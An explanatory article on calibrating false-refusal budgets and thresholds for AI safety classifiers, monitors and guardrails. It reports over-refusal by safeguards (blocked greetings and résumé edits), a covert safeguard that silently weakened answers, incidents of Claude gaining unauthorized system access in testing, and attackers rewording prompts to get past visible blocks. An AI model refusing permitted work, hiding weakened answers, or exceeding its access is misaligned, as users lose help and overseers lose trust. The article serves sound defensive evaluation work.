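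Users complained from the first day. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news article on the launch, lists bug reports about blocked greetings and about a refusal to help edit the résumé of an application security architect. It also quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who wrote that the safeguards treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These complaints can't establish a rate, since people who have no trouble rarely post about it, but they show which users the safety margin inconvenienced.

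Anthropic then changed its classifiers to flag more requests in some cases and fewer in others. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. According to Axios, the September release of Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users.

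In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses and retrained it, which may have made it better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic also moved the boundary so that fewer probably harmless requests fell inside the margin. The company checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. A reader would need the classifier's detection rate on the same attacks before and after the change to tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier.

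A hidden safeguard can draw criticism even if its flag rate is low. Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which is within every budget discussed so far. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a major backlash, after which the company apologized and made the safeguard visible. Users who don't know that an answer was weakened may rely on it, instead of rephrasing the request or using another model as they could after a visible refusal.

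Secrecy had also helped keep the rate of false positives low. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible may well have increased false positives, but users still had good reason to prefer it.

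### When a flag leads to another check

If a flag only sends a request to a second classifier, a false flag uses some computation and perhaps adds a short delay. The combined FPR is the first stage's FPR multiplied by the share of its false flags that the second stage confirms. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests and the second confirms 1% of those, the combined FPR is 0.1%. The first stage should be allowed a high FPR because the second can't catch attacks that the first doesn't flag. At an FPR of 10%, the strong guard in the worked example flags 96% of attacks.

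Anthropic used an extreme version of this arrangement to search its records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. A 1.9% flag rate was manageable for an automated search of old transcripts, but if each flag had been a refusal, there would have been more than two million refusals for every incident found.

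### When a flag leads to later review

The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues developed at Anthropic runs at an FPR of 1%, ten times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for refusals. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to record whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. The user sees none of this. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), the method adds under 2% to computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

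A false flag in this system takes up reviewers' time, and intrudes on the user's privacy if a member of staff reads the harmless conversation, but it doesn't interrupt anyone. Reading every flagged conversation would take too long. At this rate, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false flags, which would take more than 300 hours to review at two minutes each. The priority score makes the workload manageable. Self-assessment flags 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates high-priority, compared with 78% of everything that classifier flags. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organization each night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

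Grouping flags by account also lowers the detection rate a monitor needs. In a case described in the same report, self-assessment exposed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. A monitor that caught one in a hundred of those would still have produced a thousand flags on one account. If errors were independent, harmless accounts would seldom collect many flags, but a security engineer might collect dozens, for the same reason that Fable 5's fallbacks clustered.

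Both figures measure agreement with that classifier, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower. If the stronger classifier recognizes 80% of harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one, self-assessment catches 78% of that 80%, or 62% of all harmful conversations, plus an unknown share of the 20% that the classifier misses. Its true detection rate could then be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The FPR has the same weakness, since a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. This could well happen, because Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The measured detection rate could also be too high, because Claude learned the task from the assessments of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is likely to miss the same kinds of harm as that model, which the agreement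 rate can't reveal if the classifier misses them too.

Self-assessment performs much worse as a live filter. When Anthropic tested it that way, 凤凰网 reports, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block learns which wording caused it and can try another. Keeping the flags hidden removes that feedback, but the attacker then receives the answer before anyone reviews the conversation. That delay may be tolerable for a scam that needs thousands of messages, since staff can close the account partway through. When a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, the operator still needs a guard that blocks, with a false-refusal budget that accounts for the people it will wrongly refuse.

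## How is a threshold set to meet the budget, and how sure can one be that it does?

For a single guard, the threshold depends only on benign data, so evaluators who disagree about which attacks matter can still agree on the threshold. With a 1% budget and 1,000 benign prompts, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score, which leaves ten prompts above it.

The calibration prompts should be new to the guard. A guard tends to give lower scores to benign prompts it trained on, so calibrating on those puts the threshold too low for new prompts. Tong and colleagues avoided this by setting aside half of the benign sample before training. Tehabsim and colleagues removed calibration prompts that one of the detectors already used as reference examples.

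Software can also introduce an error, because many statistics packages compute a quantile by interpolating between neighbouring scores, which may be far apart near the top of the range. The sample code in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, uses the higher of the two scores instead.

The threshold is chosen to give an FPR of 1% on the calibration prompts, so the operator can check it only by measuring the FPR on separate prompts. That measurement has its own error. If the guard flags 10 of 1,000 fresh prompts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. This figure is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of 10 or fewer flags. For k flags among m prompts, the bound is the 95% quantile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution. *ShiftGuard*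 (2026), a paper on image classification, uses the same bound to choose thresholds.

The more familiar normal approximation works well enough when there are many flags. Sharma and colleagues used it for the 19 extra refusals they found in 5,000 conversations. If those 19 are treated as a simple count, the approximation gives an interval of 0.21% to 0.55%, and the exact method gives 0.23% to 0.59%. But with no flags in 1,000 prompts, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, while the exact upper bound is 0.3%.

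### Tied scores and guards that only give a label

The quantile rule assumes that the operator can place the threshold anywhere. But suppose a guard rates each prompt with a whole number from 0 to 10, and among 1,000 benign prompts, 19 get an 8 and 6 get a 9 or 10. Flagging prompts rated 9 or higher gives an FPR of 0.6%, and flagging those rated 8 or higher gives 2.5%, so no threshold gives 1%.

An operator who has to stay within a 1% budget would choose the threshold with a 0.6% FPR. The simplest way to compare another guard is to set it to 0.6% as well. An evaluator could also flag a random 4 in 19 of the prompts rated 8, which brings the FPR to exactly 1%. Neyman-Pearson theory allows this, and it is fair in principle, but it would work poorly in a live service because the same harmless prompt would sometimes get an answer and sometimes not, and an attacker could resubmit a prompt until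 it passed.

A guard with a fine-grained score may still come with a threshold that was not chosen to meet a budget. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores risk from 0 to 100 and sets the threshold either at a fixed value (20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose policies) or at the value with the best F1 on labelled data. An evaluator can instead apply the quantile rule to the same scores.

Many guards are language models that answer with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A usable score is usually available too, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, prompt the model up to the point where its verdict should appear, then take the probabilities of the two labels and rescale them to sum to one. This score worked much better than asking the model to state its confidence in words, which detected nothing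 at an FPR of 1% on several datasets. Ties alone can produce that result, because if more than 1% of benign prompts receive the highest possible score, only a threshold that flags nothing meets the budget.

Guards that reason before answering pose a similar problem. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a guard and found that, at an FPR of 1%, it caught 40.0% of unsafe content when it answered directly but 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning made it more accurate overall. In one example, a Llama model without the fine-tuning initially gave a safe input a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% as it reasoned. When mistakes have the same near-certain score as correct detections, no threshold can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one.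 At a 1% budget, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

An operator who cannot see a guard's probabilities can still change its instructions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) adjusts the system prompt and uses a statistical test to certify that the resulting guard's error rate stays within a limit.

### Guards that score an answer as it is written

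Some output guards update their score with every token and stop the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. They can't take back text the user has already seen or restore an answer they have cut off, so only the highest score in each answer matters. To calibrate such a guard, the operator runs it on complete benign answers, records the maximum score for each one, and applies the quantile rule to those maxima. Calibrating on individual tokens would stop too many benign answers. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, the guard would stop 39% of 500-token answers.

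Scoring only the finished answer also gives the wrong threshold, since a guard may flag an answer partway through that it would judge safe at the end. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this in *SentGuard* with a "streaming false-positive rate", the share of safe responses that a guard flags at any point. On their own benchmark, the guard WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4% on complete responses but flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point during streaming. Their own guard, trained on partial responses, had a streaming rate of 7.41% across five benchmarks, which is still far above the budgets that operators of large services want.

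The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* interrupts 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of benign ones when it checks them sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5. According to the paper, this threshold is meant for catching harm early, and a deployment with a small false-positive budget would have to give up some detection.

Because the maximum is sensitive to brief spikes, one odd token can stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging their probe's output over 16 tokens during training and using a moving average in deployment. Smoothing changes the maxima, so the operator has to apply the same smoothing during calibration as in deployment. The calibration answers should also be about as long as real ones, since a longer answer gives the score more chances to spike.

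### Setting several thresholds together

When an input guard and an output guard protect the same model, the system refuses a benign request if either guard flags it. Many pairs of thresholds can therefore meet the same budget. Suppose the strong and weaker guards from the worked example make independent errors, and the operator allows a combined FPR of 1%.

| FPR of strong guard | FPR of weaker guard | Attacks that at least one guard flags |
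|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 76% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 70% |
| 0% | 1% | 37% |

The best split here gives most of the budget to the strong guard and a small share to the weaker one, which catches some attacks that the strong one misses. Real guards' errors overlap to an unknown degree, so the evaluator has to measure the combinations directly. This takes little compute because each guard scores every prompt only once. A program then tries all pairs of thresholds on the stored scores, discards those over budget and keeps the pair with the highest TPR.

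Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their chemical-weapons classifiers with a sweep of this kind. They chose the pair that maximised TPR on their jailbreak dataset, subject to three limits on the FPR of the full system:

| Benign data | Limit |
|---|---|
| WildChat conversations with several turns | 0.5 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| WildChat conversations with one turn | 5% in total |
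| OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 5 percentage points more than without classifiers |

A limit on added FPR counts only the refusals that the guards cause, while a limit on total FPR also counts the model's own. On the chemistry-related WildChat conversations mentioned earlier, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The system would have met a 5-point limit on added FPR but exceeded a 5% limit on total FPR.

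Added FPR is the more natural measure of the false refusals a guard causes, but it depends on the model as well as the guard. If a guard flags 2% of benign prompts and the model would have refused half of those anyway, the guard adds 1 percentage point. With a model that would have refused none of them, the same guard adds 2 points, although users of that system may see fewer refusals overall. Two guards' added rates can therefore be compared only when both guards are used with the same model.

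A cascade needs a different approach because it refuses a request only if both stages flag it. The 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set for the second stage therefore caps the refusal rate of the whole cascade. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming.

An evaluator who uses attacks to choose the thresholds needs different attacks to score the result, because the best-scoring pair of thresholds in a sweep wins partly by happening to suit the attacks used to choose it. Suppose 20 pairs all have a true TPR of 75%, and the evaluator tests them on 200 attacks. If their errors were independent, the best pair would appear to catch about 81%. In practice, neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same attacks, so the bias is smaller, but it still favours the defense with more settings to tune. Developers may have kept a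 dataset out of classifier training but used it to set the thresholds, so a reader should check for both uses.

Cunningham and colleagues tested ensembles that take a weighted average of two classifiers' outputs. They chose the weights for each pair to minimise attack success on the test set itself. This gave the ensembles an advantage over single classifiers, which have no weights to tune. The advantage was probably slight for their best ensemble, since they found that equal weights did almost as well. Human red teamers made new attempts against the later production system, which had weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so those results don't have this bias.

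### How many benign prompts are enough?

A calibration sample may by chance contain too few of the benign prompts that score high. The threshold then ends up too low, and the guard exceeds its false-refusal budget in use. If the calibration prompts are independent draws from the traffic the guard will receive, one can calculate the size of this risk without knowing how the scores are distributed.

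Start with the most cautious threshold that the data can supply, the highest calibration score. Let q be the score that exactly 1% of all benign traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if all n calibration prompts scored below q. Each does so with probability 0.99, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99ⁿ. To keep this chance to 5%, the operator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1,

or 299 prompts. For a budget α and an accepted risk δ, the requirement is n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

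| Budget | Benign prompts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The number of calibration prompts needed is roughly three divided by the budget. With fewer, no threshold taken from the calibration scores can give the required confidence that the false-refusal rate is within budget, and the operator has to collect more data, raise the budget or accept a larger risk of exceeding it.

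These are minimum sizes, and they are expensive in missed attacks. A threshold at the highest of 299 scores gives an FPR of 0.33% on average, well under the 1% allowed. With more data, the operator can let some calibration prompts score above the threshold and still have the same confidence. If r of them do, the threshold is too low exactly when no more than r of the n prompts score above q. The number that score above q follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exceeding the budget is

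v(r) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r.

Tong and colleagues propose a rule that is equivalent to taking the largest r for which v(r) is at most δ. They write it in terms of the threshold's rank, k = n − r, which is why statisticians call it an order-statistic rule. Setting r to zero gives the earlier formula. If scores are tied, the true risk can only be lower than v(r).

The table applies the rule to a 1% budget with 95% confidence. The last column gives the detection rate at the average FPR for the strong guard in the worked example.

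| Benign prompts | Above the threshold, plain quantile | Above the threshold, order-statistic rule | Average FPR under the rule | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.70% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |

With 1,000 benign prompts, the plain quantile leaves ten prompts above the threshold and has a 58% chance of exceeding the budget. Leaving only four above it cuts that chance to 3%, but the guard then catches 66% of attacks instead of 75%. Calibrating on more benign prompts recovers most of this loss, so a developer can raise a guard's detection rate without improving the guard or accepting a higher risk of exceeding the budget. A comparison should therefore calibrate every guard with the same rule and the same number of prompts. Otherwise, a guard whose threshold was set conservatively will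 look worse than one whose threshold is a plain quantile.

A sweep over many pairs of thresholds needs a further correction, because each extra pair is another chance for one to appear within budget by luck. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes Learn-Then-Test, a framework that tests every candidate against the budget and corrects for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides δ by that number. With 50 settings for each of two guards, or 2,500 pairs, this raises the minimum sample for a 1% budget from 299 prompts to 1,077. *ShiftGuard* similarly uses bounds that hold for every rule on a grid at once, so they remain valid after the researchers pick the best rule, as long as they fixed the grid beforehand. An operator with plenty of data could instead choose a pair on one half of the data and test only that pair on the other.

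### A case with 200 prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated one set of thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, with a 5% budget. The plain quantile leaves ten of those prompts above the threshold. A sample of 200 can easily be unrepresentative. Even on new prompts of the same kind, the true FPR has a 5% chance of exceeding about 8.3%.

The researchers then measured the realised FPR on sets of 500 prompts, which adds a second source of random variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the combined effect follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. For these sample sizes, the 95% limit is about 9%, which Tehabsim and colleagues used as their bound. A measured rate of 8% against a target of 5% would therefore have been weak evidence of a problem. Most of the rates they measured on real users'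 prompts were above 9%, which suggested that those prompts differed from the curated ones.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Several recent papers set thresholds with conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. In the version known as split conformal prediction, the operator keeps a calibration set separate from the training data. For a guard, the recipe in Angelopoulos and Bates is to place the threshold at the calibration score with rank

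k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, k is 991, so nine prompts score above the threshold instead of ten.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and the new benign prompt are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable, though exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition. If it holds and there are no ties, the new prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the score's chance of exceeding the kth calibration score is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Here that is 10/1,001, just under 1%, whereas the plain quantile gives 11/1,001, slightly over 1%.

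The argument is short and assumes nothing about the guard. The method also needs much less data than the order-statistic rule, only 99 benign prompts for a 1% budget and 999 for a 0.1% budget. But its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The FPR of any one threshold may be above the budget. In the example with 1,000 prompts, there is a 46% chance that it is above 1%, and the middle 90% of possible thresholds have FPRs from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

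Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, raise this objection for engineering models, where data for a particular part of an aircraft may be scarce. They propose a guarantee for the single predictor that the engineer will use. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction for monitors of language models, between control "in expectation" and control "with high probability". The high-probability version usually needs more calibration data and gives a more conservative threshold. An operator who will calibrate once and then serve millions of people has good reason to want it, since a guarantee that holds on average over possible thresholds may not hold for the one deployed.

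Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes, but their example uses an error rate of 10%, where 1,000 points typically keep the true rate between 8% and 12%. At a budget of 0.1%, the same number of points leaves a 37% chance that the true rate exceeds the budget and a 5% chance that it exceeds three times the budget.

Both kinds of guarantee also average over prompts, so a guard can stay within budget even if nearly all its false positives fall on one group, such as chemists. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to prevent this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group. The operator then needs enough benign prompts from every group and a way to tell which group a new prompt belongs to. A higher threshold for chemistry would also let more chemistry-related attacks through.

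Exchangeability fails if the guard's later traffic differs from the calibration set. It can also fail, less obviously, within one dataset when some users contribute many prompts, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. A thousand prompts from 50 users therefore contain less information than a thousand from different people, and the formulas above would overstate how sure the operator can be. Sampling one prompt per user avoids this second problem.

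*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) instead assumes that a benign prompt is exchangeable with its own paraphrases. The method compares each prompt's score with the scores of its paraphrases, which gives each prompt its own threshold. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which fails if a paraphrase sounds more suspicious than the original.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the detection rate

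Papers that report an interval for TPR at a budget often account only for the variation from sampling attacks. Suppose the strong guard catches 75% of 1,000 attacks at a threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts with a 1% budget. The usual binomial interval is 75% plus or minus 2.7 points. But another sample of benign prompts would have given a different threshold and therefore a different TPR. Including that variation widens the interval to nearly 8 points either way. Testing more attacks would barely narrow it, while calibrating on 10,000 benign prompts would narrow it to about 3.6 points either way.

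The right interval depends on the question. An operator who has already fixed a threshold and wants to know how many attacks it stops can use the narrow interval. A matched comparison needs the wide one because it estimates how good the guard is at an FPR of 1%, and nobody knows exactly which threshold gives that rate.

Bootstrapping both sets produces the wide interval. The evaluator draws a new benign sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recalculates the threshold. The evaluator then draws a new sample of attacks in the same way and calculates TPR at the new threshold. After a few thousand repetitions (Tehabsim and colleagues used 2,000), the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

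The bootstrap becomes unreliable when only a few benign prompts determine the threshold, because it can't draw a score higher than the highest one observed. Using the ranks of the scores is safer. With 1,000 benign prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the threshold for a true FPR of 1% lies between the 5th and the 18th highest scores. Calculating TPR at both scores gives a range, which for the strong guard would typically be about 66% to 82%. For a 0.1% budget, there is a 37% chance that the correct threshold is higher than every score in the sample, so the evaluator can't set a lower limit on TPR with 95% confidence from 1,000 prompts.

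Tong and colleagues extend this idea to the whole curve with NP-ROC bands. For each budget, the band gives lower and upper limits for TPR that account for uncertainty in both the threshold and the detection rate. One classifier beats another at a given budget if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. In a test on gene data from 498 tumour samples, one method beat a second at most budgets, but its band overlapped with that of a third at every budget.

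Requiring that the bands not overlap is a strict test, and evaluators can use a more sensitive one when both guards have scored the same prompts. Suppose guard A catches 750 of 1,000 attacks and guard B catches 720. If the guards were tested on separate sets of 1,000 attacks, a gap of 30 could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But if they were tested on the same attacks and disagreed on only 90, with A alone catching 60 and B alone catching 30, McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements, gives a p-value of about 0.002.

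McNemar's test treats the two thresholds as fixed, so it can show that A beats B at these settings without showing that A is better at a true FPR of 1%. A paired bootstrap accounts for error from both the choice of thresholds and the sample of attacks. In each repetition, the evaluator uses the same resampled benign prompts to reset both thresholds and the same resampled attacks to score both guards, then records the difference in TPR. If an unusual batch of benign prompts pushes both thresholds up, much of the effect cancels out in the difference.

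Threshold uncertainty matters most when an attack family's scores lie close together. In one case that Tehabsim and colleagues examined, a detector's TPR on one family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A threshold calibrated on 200 prompts with a 5% budget could produce either result by chance. An average TPR of, say, 56% would describe neither, so the evaluator should report the full range.

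The 500 prompts in this family all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the text added to it, so a bootstrap that treats them as 500 independent attacks will give an interval that is far too narrow. When several prompts share a request, it is better to resample requests and keep each one's prompts together, but that is impossible here because there is only one request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a new set with 850 different requests. The detector's TPR on this set at the original threshold was 11.2%, almost the same as before.

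## Which benign prompts should set the threshold?

The methods for setting a threshold assume that the calibration prompts resemble the benign prompts the guard will later receive. If they don't, a larger sample or a more careful estimate of the quantile won't help. At the same threshold, the same guard might flag 1% of the questions people ask a general chatbot, 20% of chemists' questions and none of the problems in a mathematics exam. An FPR of 1% is therefore incomplete without the name of the benign set it was measured on.

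### What each kind of prompt measures

| Benign prompts | Examples | Whose false refusals the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | Dolly, Alpaca | Nobody's in particular: people or models wrote the prompts as training material |
| Public chat logs | WildChat, ToxicChat | People who used certain public chatbots |
| A developer's own traffic | Claude.ai conversations | The developer's current users |
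| Hard benign prompts | XSTest, OR-Bench | People whose harmless requests look harmful |
| Specialist requests | Prompts from biologists or network defenders | One profession |

Curated instructions are easy to obtain and nearly all harmless, but they are tidier than what people type into a chatbot. Chat logs include pasted documents, role-play, insults and half-finished questions. They also include some harmful requests, which someone has to remove before using the rest as a benign set. Even then, a log from a public chatbot may poorly represent the inputs to a coding assistant, which reads thousands of lines of other people's files.

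A developer's own traffic is the closest match to real use, although outside researchers can rarely see it. It also reflects the safeguards already in place. A biologist whose harmless questions keep triggering a guard may stop asking them, and later logs will then contain fewer of the prompts that the guard wrongly flags.

Hard benign prompts test whether a guard reacts to alarming words or to what the user wants. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, including one that asks how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has 80,000 supposedly benign prompts, but most evaluators use its hard subset of about 1,000. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as prompts selected to make at least three language models refuse. The refusal rate on that subset is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users are refused, because the subset leaves out the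 prompts that models handle well.

### What happens when curated prompts set the threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds set on Dolly work on real users' prompts. They tested five detectors on each of four open models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four detectors use the model's internal state. MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with banks of known benign and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks the model's activations for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the text is.

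For each of the 20 detector-model pairs, the threshold was set to give a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) on 200 Dolly prompts, then applied to 500 benign prompts from each of two chat logs, ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, MTK's FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of the WildChat prompts but caught under 4% of attacks.

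The small calibration set does not explain these results. Of the 20 rates on ToxicChat, 16 were above about 9%, the most that chance could plausibly explain. The researchers also recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, which gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did. On held-out Dolly prompts, the Dolly threshold for MTK on Llama-2 gave an FPR close to 5%, so it was reasonable for Dolly even though it did not suit real users.

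Alternatively, the chat logs may have contained jailbreaks that the guards correctly flagged. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference, but this check would miss subtler attacks, and WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process.

A third explanation applies only to MTK and the linear probe. Their 800 benign reference examples included 300 other Dolly prompts, which may have led them to score Dolly as unusually safe. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity, which had no Dolly examples, also exceeded the budget on all four models. The most likely explanation is that most detectors score real users' harmless prompts as more suspicious than curated ones.

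Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over twelve widely differing attack families.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | FPR on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
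| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly thresholds, MTK seems to be the best of the five detectors and leads GradSafe by 19 points. With the ToxicChat thresholds, it is third, 13 points behind GradSafe. Matching the detectors on Dolly gave them all a 5% false-refusal budget, but MTK then flagged three times as many real prompts as GradSafe, so much of its lead came from being stricter.

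The losses on the other models were often larger. The linear probe's average detection on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%, and GradSafe's on Mistral fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, which are both real chat logs, than from Dolly to either one, but the FPR still changed.

### The case for hard benign prompts

A crude defense can appear to cause almost no false refusals when it is tested on ordinary prompts. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested defenses for diffusion language models in *Beyond the Prompt*. These models fill in many masked positions in parallel instead of writing one word after another. Two of the defenses change the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave safely, and RPO adds a suffix optimised against attacks. The researchers counted refusals on 180 items from each of three ordinary benchmarks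 (science questions, mathematics and programming) and on 180 XSTest prompts.

| LLaDA-8B with | Refusals on ordinary benchmarks | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 12.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 0.9% | 20.6% |
| RPO | 0.2% | 28.3% |

On the ordinary items, RPO refused one of 540 and Self-Reminder refused five, so both would pass a 1% budget. The ranking reverses on XSTest, where RPO added 16 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate and Self-Reminder added 8.

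However, the pattern depends on the model. On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, Self-Reminder barely changed the XSTest refusal rate, from 28.3% to 27.5%, while RPO roughly doubled it to 58.0%. RPO also made Dream-7B refuse 11.7% of the programming tasks, so the problem would have shown up on the ordinary benchmarks.

The exam-style items in this study are an even easier test than chat logs, which contain some alarming words. Hard prompts also produce enough errors to study, unlike samples of ordinary traffic. A guard with an FPR of 0.1% flags about one prompt in a thousand from a chat log. If it flags 12% of XSTest, a developer can read the 30 mistakes and see what they have in common.

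### The case against calibrating on them

Using hard benign prompts to set the threshold causes problems. Suppose the strong guard from the worked example gives these prompts an average score of 1, compared with 0 for ordinary prompts and 3 for attacks, and that one request in 200 is a hard benign prompt.

| Threshold set for 1% on | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
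|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| Hard prompts | 0.04% | 1% | 37% |

In the first row, hard prompts account for under 5% of all false positives because they are rare. In the second, the guard refuses about one in 2,000 harmless requests overall and misses more than half of the attacks it could have caught within a 1% budget. A guard exceeds its budget if the calibration prompts are too easy and leaves most of it unused if they are too hard.

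Hard sets also give inconsistent results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that several models refuse a much larger share of XSTest than of OR-Bench, even though OR-Bench prompts were selected for difficulty. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that the guard JBShield flagged one of 805 ordinary instructions and none of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, while Llama Guard flagged 1.4% and 2.2%, respectively. As the paper notes, JBShield's low rates reflect a more permissive detection rule, so they don't show that it is the better guard.

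Small changes in wording can also affect refusals. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five paraphrases for each of 2,000 prompts from hard benign sets and found cases in which a model accepted one phrasing of a harmless request but refused a close paraphrase. The refusal rate on the full collection ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. On these prompts, a system built on that Llama model would exceed a whole-system budget of 1%, or even 50%, at any guard threshold, because the model alone refuses more than that.

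The most serious objection is that many of these prompts may not be benign. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge a random tenth of several prompt sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset. By majority vote, the volunteers judged about half of the supposedly benign OR-Bench prompts toxic. Nearly all of them objected to a prompt asking how to express controversial opinions online without detection, and they split evenly on one asking how to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. If the volunteers are right, a guard that allows every OR-Bench prompt is too lenient, and calibrating on OR-Bench rewards that leniency.

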